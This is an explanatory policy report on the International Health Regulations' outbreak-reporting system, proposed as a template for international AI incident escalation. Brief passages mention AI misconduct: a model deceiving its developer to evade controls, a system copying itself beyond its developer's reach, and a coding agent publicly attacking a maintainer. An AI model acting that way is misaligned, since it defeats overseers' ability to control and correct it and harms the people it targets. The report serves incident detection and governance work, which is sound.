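# The International Health Regulations and pandemic alerts as a template for AI emergencies

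## What are the International Health Regulations, and why are they proposed as a pattern for AI?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to health risks that cross borders. Under these rules, a government that finds a dangerous outbreak on its territory must quickly tell the World Health Organization (WHO), and the head of WHO can declare a global emergency. By the end of 2025 the rules bound 197 countries, which they call "States Parties". No comparable rules exist for artificial intelligence (AI), and several writers on AI policy have proposed creating them.

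WHO, founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for health. Delegates of its member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which takes the organisation's main decisions and appoints its head, the Director-General. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has held the post since 2017. In a speech that WHO (2026) released in September, Tedros recalled an event in New York, soon after the 2017 election, on whether the world was ready for the next pandemic. Tedros said at the time that it was not.

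The Assembly can make international law in two ways. It can adopt a convention, which binds only the countries that ratify it. It can also adopt regulations on quarantine and other procedures that keep disease from spreading between countries, a power that *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* traces to WHO's founding mandate. Regulations, and any later amendments to them, take effect for every member that does not object before a deadline. The IHR are the main example of such regulations.

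### From quarantine conferences to the rules of 2005

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, governments dealt with epidemics on their own, largely through quarantine, which dates back to medieval Venice. As trade and travel sped up, differing national quarantines disrupted shipping and offered doubtful protection. In 1851 France hosted the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris, where states tried to agree on common measures against cholera, plague and yellow fever. Thirteen more conferences followed by 1938, producing conventions in 1892, 1903, 1912 and 1926. According to *An Awkward Fit*, a history of international health politics, these agreements aimed to contain a few well-defined diseases, mostly those spreading from Asia to Europe and North America, and left all the practical work to national governments.

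The conventions were also slow to take effect because each needed formal ratification. Richards complained in *The Port Health Service* that this always took years, and governments sometimes withdrew an agreement they had already given. The Assembly could avoid this problem by making regulations, and it used that power early, adopting the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* lists the six diseases they covered as cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus.

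The Assembly gave the rules their present name in 1969. Their stated purpose was maximum protection against the spread of disease with "minimum interference with world traffic", which *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* takes as typical of the whole period. The epidemiologist David Heymann explained the rules at the 2022 *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, a meeting on influenza and other pandemic threats. A government told WHO when it found cholera, plague, yellow fever or smallpox, WHO sent out a weekly bulletin, and other countries then applied the border measures the rules allowed. Only three diseases remained on the list after smallpox was eradicated, and Ebola, first identified in 1976, was never added.

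The system decayed because governments had reason to hide outbreaks. A country that reported cholera could expect other countries to restrict its trade and travellers, often far beyond what the rules permitted, so some governments did not report it. WHO could do little about this because the 1969 rules let it use only information that governments supplied. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, Baker and Fidler (2006) write that the rules also provided no way to investigate a risk quickly and no plan for helping countries build the surveillance they lacked. They judge that the regulations had lost their effectiveness by the mid-1990s, if not earlier.

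In 1995 the Assembly asked for a revision. While that work was under way, WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), through which it sends experts from partner institutions to outbreaks. The first known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, occurred in Foshan, in southern China, in November 2002. China feared for its economy and trade and was slow to disclose the epidemic. Negotiators stepped up their work in 2004, the Assembly adopted the new text on 23 May 2005, and the rules entered into force in June 2007.

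The rewrite kept the old name but changed most of the rules. It replaced a short list of diseases with an open definition that includes any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". The rules can therefore cover a chemical leak or a deliberate release of a pathogen as well as a natural epidemic. WHO may now use reports from anyone, including the press and private organisations. Each state must also build a working system for finding outbreaks, whereas the old rules only required it to report them. WHO's members amended the text again in 2024 and adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. They are still negotiating the treaty's annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them.

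### The chain of steps

The present rules link seven steps.

1. States detect dangerous events through routine surveillance, for which the IHR require "core capacities": the minimum abilities to detect, assess, report and respond, from the local clinic up to the national ministry.
2. National officials assess an event within 48 hours, using the Annex 2 decision instrument, a flowchart of questions about how serious and unusual the event is and how likely it is to spread abroad or disrupt travel and trade.
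3. If the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.
4. When a report reaches WHO by some other route, WHO seeks verification, which means that it asks the state concerned to confirm or deny the report, and the state owes a first reply within 24 hours.
5. The Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal global alert, after hearing the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts whom the Director-General picks for the event.
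6. With the declaration the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which advise states on matters such as screening travellers and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.
7. WHO assists the affected country, if that country wants help, with technical guidance and with teams of experts.

WHO does not always first hear of an event through official channels. Hardiman (2012), writing from the WHO department that coordinates the rules, reported in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* that all but one of the States Parties had set up a Focal Point within five years of the rules taking effect. Yet these offices mainly supplied official information about events that WHO had first heard of informally, for instance from the media.

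A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The word "potentially" keeps the threshold fairly low. The threshold for notifying WHO is lower still, since a state must report any event that may turn out to be a PHEIC. Baker and Fidler expected from the start that most notified events would never become one.

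Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further criteria. The disease must meet, or be at high risk of meeting, each of the first three: it spreads widely in several states, exceeds what their health systems can handle, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth is that the event calls for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society. The amendments also require every state to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the country carries out the rules at home. A state may give that job to its Focal Point or to a separate body.

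### What WHO cannot do

WHO has no right to enter a country without its government's consent. Its mandate allows it to give emergency aid when a government requests or accepts it. Similarly, the IHR require WHO to offer help assessing a possible emergency when it learns of one, but the state may decline. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* recounts that in early 2003 China obstructed the entry of WHO teams that had come to investigate SARS. The 2005 revision of the IHR gave WHO no power to overrule a government that did the same.

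WHO also cannot order anyone to do anything during an emergency. The IHR define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". States may adopt stricter measures if they can give scientific grounds and restrict traffic no more than necessary, and WHO can only ask them to reconsider. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the first event to become a PHEIC, several countries imposed travel and trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended. Hardiman reports that some of them dropped or changed these measures after hearing from WHO's staff, which implies that others did not.

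A state that breaks the Regulations faces no penalty, such as a fine for reporting late, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over it. States in dispute are supposed to negotiate. They may agree to ask the Director-General to settle the matter, and they go to arbitration only if both have accepted it. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all States Parties to help put the Regulations into effect, but its terms describe it as "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

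WHO's remaining powers are to gather information and speak publicly. It can collect reports without a government's permission, and the Director-General can declare an emergency even if the affected state disagrees. Baker and Fidler thought this would give governments less reason to hide an outbreak, because the news would probably get out anyway, as it did with SARS. They were less sure that states would respect the limits on border restrictions any better than they had under the old rules, and the events of 2009 partly supported that doubt.

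### AI incidents and AI emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that laws and incident databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must actually have occurred. In one of the paper's test cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but someone with worse intentions could have done a great deal of damage. Under a definition limited to actual harm, the case would barely count as an incident.

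*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, by the law scholar Jon Truby, defines an AI emergency as an AI incident, confirmed or suspected, that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds one country's ability to cope. Truby includes suspected cases because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and governments might have to act before anyone could prove that AI was involved. In one respect the bar is higher than for a PHEIC, which need only *potentially* require a coordinated response. The requirement that an incident exceed a country's ability to cope is closer to the definition of a pandemic emergency. The Moltbook exposure would not qualify. A state-sponsored espionage campaign comes nearer, in which hackers used Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, against critical infrastructure in several countries until Anthropic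 detected and disrupted it.

Truby writes that "we have seen the general model of governance before" and names the IHR first, ahead of the treaties on nuclear accidents and the round-the-clock contact points that police forces use for cybercrime. The IHR appeal as a model for AI largely because the two fields share a problem. A government usually learns of an outbreak at home before outsiders do, and it has economic reasons to hide it. Gomez and colleagues find a similar problem with AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced models. Developers see almost all the early signs of danger and have the least institutional incentive to report them. The 1969 health rules are a warning, because they plainly required governments to report and governments evaded that duty for decades.

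Under the IHR, a single case of smallpox anywhere triggers a report, and Gomez and colleagues also want certain AI events to trigger one. Their candidates are an AI model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and a developer's loss of control over its system.

AI has parts of the first three of the seven steps and, internationally, no equivalent of the other four. Developers and public databases detect some incidents. The European Union and California require developers to report certain serious ones to the authorities, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the deadlines in the EU's code of practice as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But these reports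 go from a company to a regulator, and no worldwide treaty obliges a government to notify other countries of an AI incident. Governments have no shared instrument for assessing one, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires reports of near misses. No international body has the authority to press a government to verify a rumoured incident, to declare an AI emergency, or to issue recommendations and send help after declaring one. A network of national AI institutes works on shared methods of measurement and evaluation, and *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, calls for a new international agency that would also support incident reporting. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Truby makes the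 more modest request that each government name an AI contact point, a national office modelled on the Focal Point that answers urgent messages at any hour.

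## How does a government decide which events it must report?

The 1969 rules named the diseases to report, so governments had little to decide. Since 2007, governments have had to judge each event themselves, whatever its cause. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists infectious disease, contaminated food, natural disasters, chemical agents and radiological events as possible causes.

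The first American reports covered many kinds of events. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, a secure WHO website listed 24 events from the United States by December 2011. Twelve involved influenza, and the rest included botulism, typhoid fever, Lassa fever, contaminated heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) and an oil spill. The 1969 rules would not have required a report of any of them. Baker and Fidler add that a country must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO when it finds evidence of a health risk abroad, such as an infected traveller or a contaminated import.

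No ministry can report everything, and without a common test each country would set a different threshold for reporting. *Global Public Health Security* gives this as the reason for Annex 2. Once the rules covered more than three diseases, officials needed a procedure for deciding which events to report.

### Three boxes and four questions

The Annex 2 flowchart starts from the events that a country's surveillance has detected and sorts them into three boxes.

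The first box lists four diseases: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A state must notify WHO of even a single case that fits WHO's definition, without further analysis. According to the annex's heading, any such case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact, so negotiators had in effect answered two of the four questions in advance.

The second box lists diseases that always require an assessment but not always a report: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and West Nile fever. States can add diseases of national or regional concern, such as dengue. A few cholera cases may not need a report in a country where cholera is common, but may need one elsewhere.

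Everything else goes into the third box, including events of unknown cause. The 2024 changes, marked in a Council of the EU document, added an express requirement to assess clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", a description that fits the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan in 2019. The first box still lists the same four diseases, which do not include COVID-19.

For events in the second and third boxes, officials answer four questions. The text that WHO's members adopted in 2024 divides these into eleven smaller ones, and a "yes" to any smaller question means a "yes" to the larger question it belongs to.

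1. **Is the public health impact serious?** It is if cases or deaths are high for the place, time or population, if the event could have a high impact later, or if the country needs outside help.
2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** Examples are an unknown agent, symptoms worse than usual, or the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.
3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** Officials look for links to similar events abroad and for anything that could carry the agent over a border.
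4. **Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?** The answer is "yes" if similar events led to restrictions in the past, if the source may be an exported product, if the event coincides with an international gathering or heavy tourism, or if foreign officials or international media have asked about it.

A state must notify WHO of an event if it answers "yes" to at least two of the four questions, so eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers lead to a report. A call from a foreign journalist is enough for a "yes" to the fourth question, so a state with one other "yes" may have to report an event partly because foreign media already know about it. An event that is both serious and unusual must be reported even if nothing about it crosses a border.

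### An invented outbreak

Suppose a district hospital admits nine people with severe pneumonia in two weeks, when it normally sees one or two. Two die, and one of the nine is a nurse who cared for the others. Laboratory tests rule out influenza and SARS. The first patient fell ill ten days after coming home from a pilgrimage in a neighbouring country. Regional officials alert the health ministry at nine on Monday morning, so the ministry has until nine on Wednesday morning to assess the event.

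If the laboratory had found SARS, the ministry would have had to report even a single case without going through the questions. Because the cause is unknown, it must work through them. The impact is serious, since nine cases are many for the district and the annex lists infection among health staff as an example of serious impact. The event is also unusual, because nobody has identified the agent. These two "yes" answers are enough to require a report. If the ministry continues, it finds that the disease is spreading locally from a patient who attended an international gathering within the past month, which the annex lists as a sign that it may spread abroad. Similar outbreaks, especially SARS, have also led to travel restrictions.

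If officials finish at three on Tuesday afternoon, they must notify WHO by three on Wednesday. They need not know what the disease is.

If the nine patients were instead elderly residents of one care home, none had travelled, and the laboratory found a common bacterium, the state would not have to notify WHO. The impact might still count as serious, because the annex treats the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the answers to the other three questions would be "no". Under the IHR, a ministry that lacked the information to answer the questions should still keep WHO advised and consult it, and WHO would generally not share what it heard with other countries.

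### Do officials reach the same answer?

Many real events fall between these two cases. In late 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the Focal Points of 193 countries, and 142 replied. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and then decided whether to notify WHO. Seven experts did the same separately, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them agreed on it. The resulting paper, *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, appeared in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. WHO paid for the study, and two of its five authors worked in the WHO department responsible for the Regulations.

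On six of the ten events, between 76% and 91% of the Focal Points agreed that the event should be reported. On the other four they split almost evenly, with 54% to 60% choosing the more popular answer. Those four included a moderate rise in dengue, a local appearance of *Klebsiella* bacteria that no antibiotic could treat, and an accident with blast and burn injuries. The Focal Points split over the accident even though they largely agreed that it would neither spread abroad nor lead to restrictions. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which is in the first box. Since agreement never rose above 91%, at least 9% of the Focal Points did not say that the polio case should be reported to WHO.

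Focal Points were more likely to report an event unnecessarily than to miss one they should have reported. The typical Focal Point correctly identified four of the five events that the experts would have reported, but only two of the four that the experts would not have reported. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the Focal Points would have reported.

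About 64% of the Focal Points also broke the two-question rule at least once, usually by finding two criteria met and still deciding not to report. Across the nine events to which the rule applied, an average of 71% of respondents found two or more criteria met, 66% judged the event notifiable under the IHR, and 62% would have notified on their own judgement. Annex 2 therefore seems to have made officials more likely to report, but only by a few percentage points. Respondents from richer countries and those who used it more often made judgements slightly closer to the experts'. Half of the respondents applied Annex 2 less than once a month, and 18% had not used it in the past year.

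Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested Annex 2 on 175 real events, taken from a published list of new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections, starting with the most recent. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event, using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight whether it had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129. Annex 2 thus caught about 96% of the events of international concern, but these made up only a little over a third of the reports it called for.

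The two studies found different weak spots. Half of the answers on which Haustein's Focal Points disagreed most concerned international spread. In Edelstein's study, the answers on spread matched what later happened 81% of the time and those on restrictions 96%, but the answers on whether an event was serious matched only 50% of the time and those on whether it was unusual 58%. Haustein and colleagues measured whether officials agreed with one another, while Edelstein and colleagues measured whether one reader's forecasts came true. The 96% may also overstate how well the restrictions question works, since few outbreaks lead to restrictions and a forecast of "no" is usually right.

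In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 Focal Points and surveyed 133. Of those who answered the question, 95% called Annex 2 always or usually useful, but they found it much less helpful outside infectious disease. Some 88% thought it fully relevant to smallpox, but only 45% to chemical contamination and 27% to disease among animals. Fewer Focal Points could also get data in those fields. For a new human influenza, 95% could, compared with 29% for a radioactive spill. Half wanted numerical thresholds for each criterion, and two thirds wanted more worked cases for training.

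A list is easier to pass down to the local level than a set of questions. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, a 2009 survey of US state health departments, found that more than 90% of them required doctors and laboratories to report suspected cases of the four always-notified diseases within 24 hours. Only a quarter used WHO's questions to decide whether to report an unusual event to the federal government.

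In *Updating the International Health Regulations*, the lawyer Madaline George and the physician Rupa Patel count the unclear wording of Annex 2 among three faults in the Regulations that slowed the response to COVID-19. They want an instrument that makes it easier to recognise real threats and dismiss events that pose none. They also write that the IHR leave out antibiotic resistance, which is not quite right, since the annex lists new antibiotic resistance among its examples of a serious impact.

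The reliability studies support only part of this criticism. Annex 2 is loose, but it tends to produce too many reports, which both research teams considered acceptable as long as the total stays low. Haustein and colleagues also doubted that the flowchart explained why WHO got so little of its early information from Focal Points. They suspected poor surveillance, slow communication inside governments and political caution, the usual reasons for late reporting. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, carried out in 2019, most of the 121 respondents knew how to notify WHO and thought they had the expertise. Their difficulties included getting other ministries to cooperate.

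### Eight criteria for AI incidents

The closest thing to Annex 2 for AI is a set of criteria from a volunteer research group. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed the EU's and California's AI laws and the warning systems for disease, nuclear accidents, aviation, cybersecurity and banking. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept those that were relevant to the decision to escalate, had some precedent and could be applied with the information available in a crisis.

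The final set has eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope, then checks it against a short list of conditions that trigger immediate international escalation. If none applies, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a pattern of related incidents, what kind of harm is involved and how severe it is, whether the harm could cross borders, and whether it could be irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses. The outcome is an escalation to mobilise other countries, an alert to pass on information or offer support, or no action. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations has no equivalent of the alert.

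The team rejected intent as a criterion, partly because the IHR apply equally to natural and deliberate outbreaks. It also dropped novelty as a separate test, although one of Annex 2's four questions is whether an event is "unusual or unexpected". The team judged that other criteria already captured what matters about novelty.

The team then ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

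| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds mass-produced fake news | Escalate |
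| A network of more than 280 websites plants Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | No action (military use) |
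| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | No action (AI did not cause the harm) |

Four of the five escalated cases built up from many small acts, with no single moment that would obviously have raised an alarm. None of the ten cases involved the theft of a model's weights, confirmed AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a system that had escaped its developer's control. The conditions meant to trigger an immediate response have therefore had little testing against real events.

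The ricin case shows a drawback of asking about AI's role first. An unconfirmed link to AI, together with the suspect's existing knowledge of toxicology, led to no action, whereas under Annex 2 an unknown cause is a reason to look more closely. The framework lets assessors record how confident they are about the cause, but that confidence will often be low early in an incident, which is why Truby would include suspected AI emergencies.

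The method also differs from the health studies in that the people who designed the criteria applied them themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Nobody has yet asked 142 governments to classify the same ten AI incidents, as was done with health events.

### Four faults in the reporting rules

The exercise also tested existing law. *Designing escalation criteria* describes three design faults that would cause regulators to miss serious incidents, and the team's companion paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth.

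The EU and California define the AI incidents that must be reported mainly by harm that has already occurred. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which depend on harm: theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside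 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen. The developer may know within a day, but any resulting attack may come a year later in another country, and the developer may never learn that its model played a part. Gomez and colleagues point out that the people who could confirm the harm are not the people who saw the theft. A health rule that required confirmed harm would not require a report of smallpox until the patient had died. The EU's voluntary code of practice does better because it makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable.

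If a government judges each incident alone, one sexualised image made with Grok may fall below any threshold for an international response, even though thousands an hour may meet one. Neither law has a rule for adding small incidents together. The proposed remedy is to group incidents that occur within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model, the same behaviour in different models, or the same adversary.

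Some reporting thresholds cannot be tested quickly. An on-call engineer cannot settle whether an event infringes an obligation that protects fundamental rights, because that is a question for a court. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree in advance on measurable substitutes for such phrases. The Focal Points who asked for numerical thresholds in Annex 2 had a similar complaint.

The signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users had no starting date and no single cause, so a rule that only requires reports of specific incidents would miss them. The IHR address this problem in public health by requiring local services to detect illness or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place". AI regulators could likewise set a normal level for each kind of harm and require a report when the harm rises sharply above it. At present they have no agreed categories of harm to count,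 and private companies hold most of the data.

Better reporting by developers would still miss some events. The Russian influence campaign produced no warning signal in any AI developer's systems, but intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found it. An AI version of Annex 2 would have to accept reports from those sources as well.

### What an AI list could contain

The four diseases in the first box work well as triggers because a laboratory can confirm each one against a written definition, and because a single case is alarming wherever it occurs. The three immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose meet these two conditions to different degrees.

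Theft of weights comes closest. It is a distinct event that access records can often prove. The proposal covers only models that, without safeguards, would significantly help someone trying to misuse them. Regulators would have to decide before any theft which models qualify, because arguing about it afterwards could use up the time the rule was meant to save.

Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is also a workable reporting criterion, at least when the conversation happens on the developer's own servers. Specialists can grade the model's answer without knowing the user's intent. If someone runs a downloaded copy of a model at home, there may be no record to grade.

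Loss of control is the hardest to define, since it could mean anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to a system that copies itself out of its developer's reach. SB 53's clause on deception is a useful start because it describes a behaviour that investigators can look for. But the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and assessing that risk takes the kind of judgement that a list should avoid.

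A list of these three would have missed all five incidents that the team escalated. It would also miss any kind of event that nobody had anticipated, as the 1969 rules did when Ebola appeared. An AI instrument would therefore also need the other two boxes. The second could name events that always require an assessment, such as AI-assisted intrusions in several countries, similar harms across several developers' models, and exposures like Moltbook's. The third would cover everything else that might cross a border, including cases where AI's role is only suspected.

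Governments would not have to agree on all this at once. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators agree on a common definition of a reportable incident. It cites as a precedent how emergency responders, including Israeli and Jordanian teams practising for an earthquake, wrote joint procedures for using social media.

Copying Annex 2's tolerance for false alarms would be riskier. Most reports made under Annex 2 turn out not to matter, which health officials can tolerate because they use it so seldom. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could produce more borderline cases in a week than most Focal Points see in a year. Developers or national offices would have to filter these cases first, and they could send the alert when a case is worrying but does not justify mobilising other countries.

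## Who sends the report, and would a national AI contact point work the same way?

Once a government decides that it must report an event, its National Focal Point sends the report. The IHR require the Focal Point to be a national centre rather than one official, and WHO has a corresponding contact point in each of its six regional offices.

According to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, a country's Focal Point notifies WHO of events, answers WHO's requests for information and passes WHO's warnings to the parts of government that need them. It must also collect information from other ministries, border posts and clinics. The IHR formally make the state, rather than the Focal Point, responsible for judging whether an event is notifiable, but the state may give that job to the Focal Point or to another body. WHO also runs a secure website, the Event Information Site, where it posts alerts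 and every Focal Point's contact details, so countries can contact each other directly.

The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol updated in September 2025, describes how the UK reports health events to WHO. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is the Focal Point for the United Kingdom, its Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies. Anyone with an urgent matter telephones the agency, day or night, and follows up by email. When an event needs assessment, the Focal Point judges its likely international impact with the agency's disease specialists and any relevant national authorities, such as Scotland's. It then writes a notification, including its reasons, which the health department must approve before it goes to WHO. The department must also approve informal messages about lesser events.

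Most of the daily messages concern ordinary diseases. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) covers 951 events. Almost two thirds came from outside Australia, including cases on arriving flights and ships. Tuberculosis, legionellosis and measles made up about 69% of those reported from within the country, partly because the office helps to trace travellers who may have caught them. Australia's states and territories decide what to tell the office and when. The office's records do not show which events it passed on to WHO, so they cannot be used to check whether Australia applied Annex 2 correctly.

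### What Focal Points say about their work

In 2019 WHO commissioned a study of these offices' experiences. The researchers interviewed officials from 25 of them, then invited all 196 to answer a questionnaire. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* reports that 121 (62%) replied and 105 of those finished it. About 79% of the offices that replied were in health ministries, and most of the others were in related ministries or national institutes of public health.

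The officials were fairly experienced, with 59% having worked in the office for at least five years. Most of their problems began outside the office. Only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact the Focal Point. Nearly 10% had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. More than 35% said officials elsewhere in government had to clear a notification before it went to WHO. The true share may be higher, because another 15% had never reported an event and did not say whether they would need clearance.

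Wilson, Halabi and colleagues (2021) write in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* that, during clearance, other ministries check the accuracy of the documents and consider what harm a notification might do to the country. Many of the officials who do this are unfamiliar with the IHR.

Other ministries are also slow to supply information. In the earlier survey by Anema and colleagues, 95.5% of 133 Focal Points received surveillance data from health agencies, but only 57.9% received any from agriculture, 33.8% from environment and 16.5% from national security agencies.

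The 2019 questionnaire also asked what affected how quickly an office notified WHO.

| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| No authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
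| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |

About 69% of the offices usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% took 48 to 72 hours. The IHR require notification within 24 hours, so by their own account more than a quarter routinely missed the deadline.

Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that countries broke the rules on purpose. This is weak reassurance, because government officials were describing their own conduct in a study commissioned by WHO. About 5% did admit deciding not to notify a possible emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

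Staffing varies widely. The physician Kumanan Wilson said in WHO's podcast *Make Me Smarter on IHR* that in some poorer countries one person does the whole job, and a stand-in may know little about it. In the podcast's second episode, the law scholar Sam Halabi said that some offices in very poor countries may rely on a shared mobile phone. WHO puts turnover among the main responsible staff at about 20% a year.

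Tests suggest the offices are harder to reach than their staff think. In the 2019 survey, a little over 10% of respondents said their country had no system for keeping the office reachable at all times. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports on 16 yearly drills that WHO ran in the Western Pacific between 2008 and 2024. On average, WHO reached 99% of the participants by email but only 64% by telephone, even when it tried alternative numbers. About 80% notified WHO of the invented event, and 73% contacted another part of their government. The drills covered one region, and in an average year about a fifth of those invited did not take part.

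The type of event mattered too. In a 2022 drill about a new influenza, 88% of participants contacted another sector. In the following year's drill, which involved radiation, 52% did, although a health ministry can hardly handle a radiological event alone.

### Why the 2024 amendments added a second body

Focal Points say they must answer for their country but cannot make other ministries cooperate. The National IHR Authority is meant to fix this weakness. After COVID-19, a review committee found that many Focal Points lacked resources, authority or a suitable position in government. It recommended more senior Focal Points and a national body responsible for the IHR as a whole.

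The committee also found confusion over who was responsible for what. The 2005 text already required each state to name the authorities that would carry out health measures, but people often confused these with the Focal Point, according to *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023), a presentation from WHO's IHR secretariat. WHO had the Focal Points' telephone numbers but had never collected contact details for the other authorities, so when a country reported late, WHO could call only an office that might have had no control over the delay.

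The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), requires each state to give WHO its authority's contact details and, where appropriate, adjust its laws or administrative arrangements. *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities* (2025), by the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, separates the two roles by rank. The Focal Point does technical work and talks to WHO's contact points, while the authority works at a political level, steers policy across ministries and oversees plans and budgets. The authority should have its own funding and access to the most senior decision-makers.

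Wilson wanted responsibility to stay with the Focal Point or the agency that houses it, because ministers change often and may never have heard of the IHR before a crisis. But Halabi thought the legal duties should fall on politically responsible officials, since WHO cannot hold a communications office to account for decisions made above it. The amendments allow either arrangement.

However, the amendments do not let a Focal Point notify WHO without clearance. Resolve to Save Lives expects the new authority to coordinate other ministries, which is a weaker power than overruling them. The United Kingdom placed its authority inside UKHSA, the agency that already serves as Focal Point, and its updated protocol still requires the health department's sign-off. If a government gives the authority little seniority, the delays will probably continue.

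### Which office could speak for a country on AI?

The AI contact point that Truby proposes would have the same problems with other ministries as the Focal Point, and another with companies. In many places, the law requires doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health officials, who can then tell the Focal Point, but an AI contact point would depend on developers for most of its early evidence.

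National AI institutes could house the contact point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. They also note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

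Depending on developers' goodwill would be awkward for a contact point. If AISI were the contact point and learned during a test that a developer had lost control of a system, it would have to warn other governments, but it might then lose access to the developer's next model. A Focal Point risks harming its country's trade when it reports an outbreak, but it does not need a hospital's permission to keep working.

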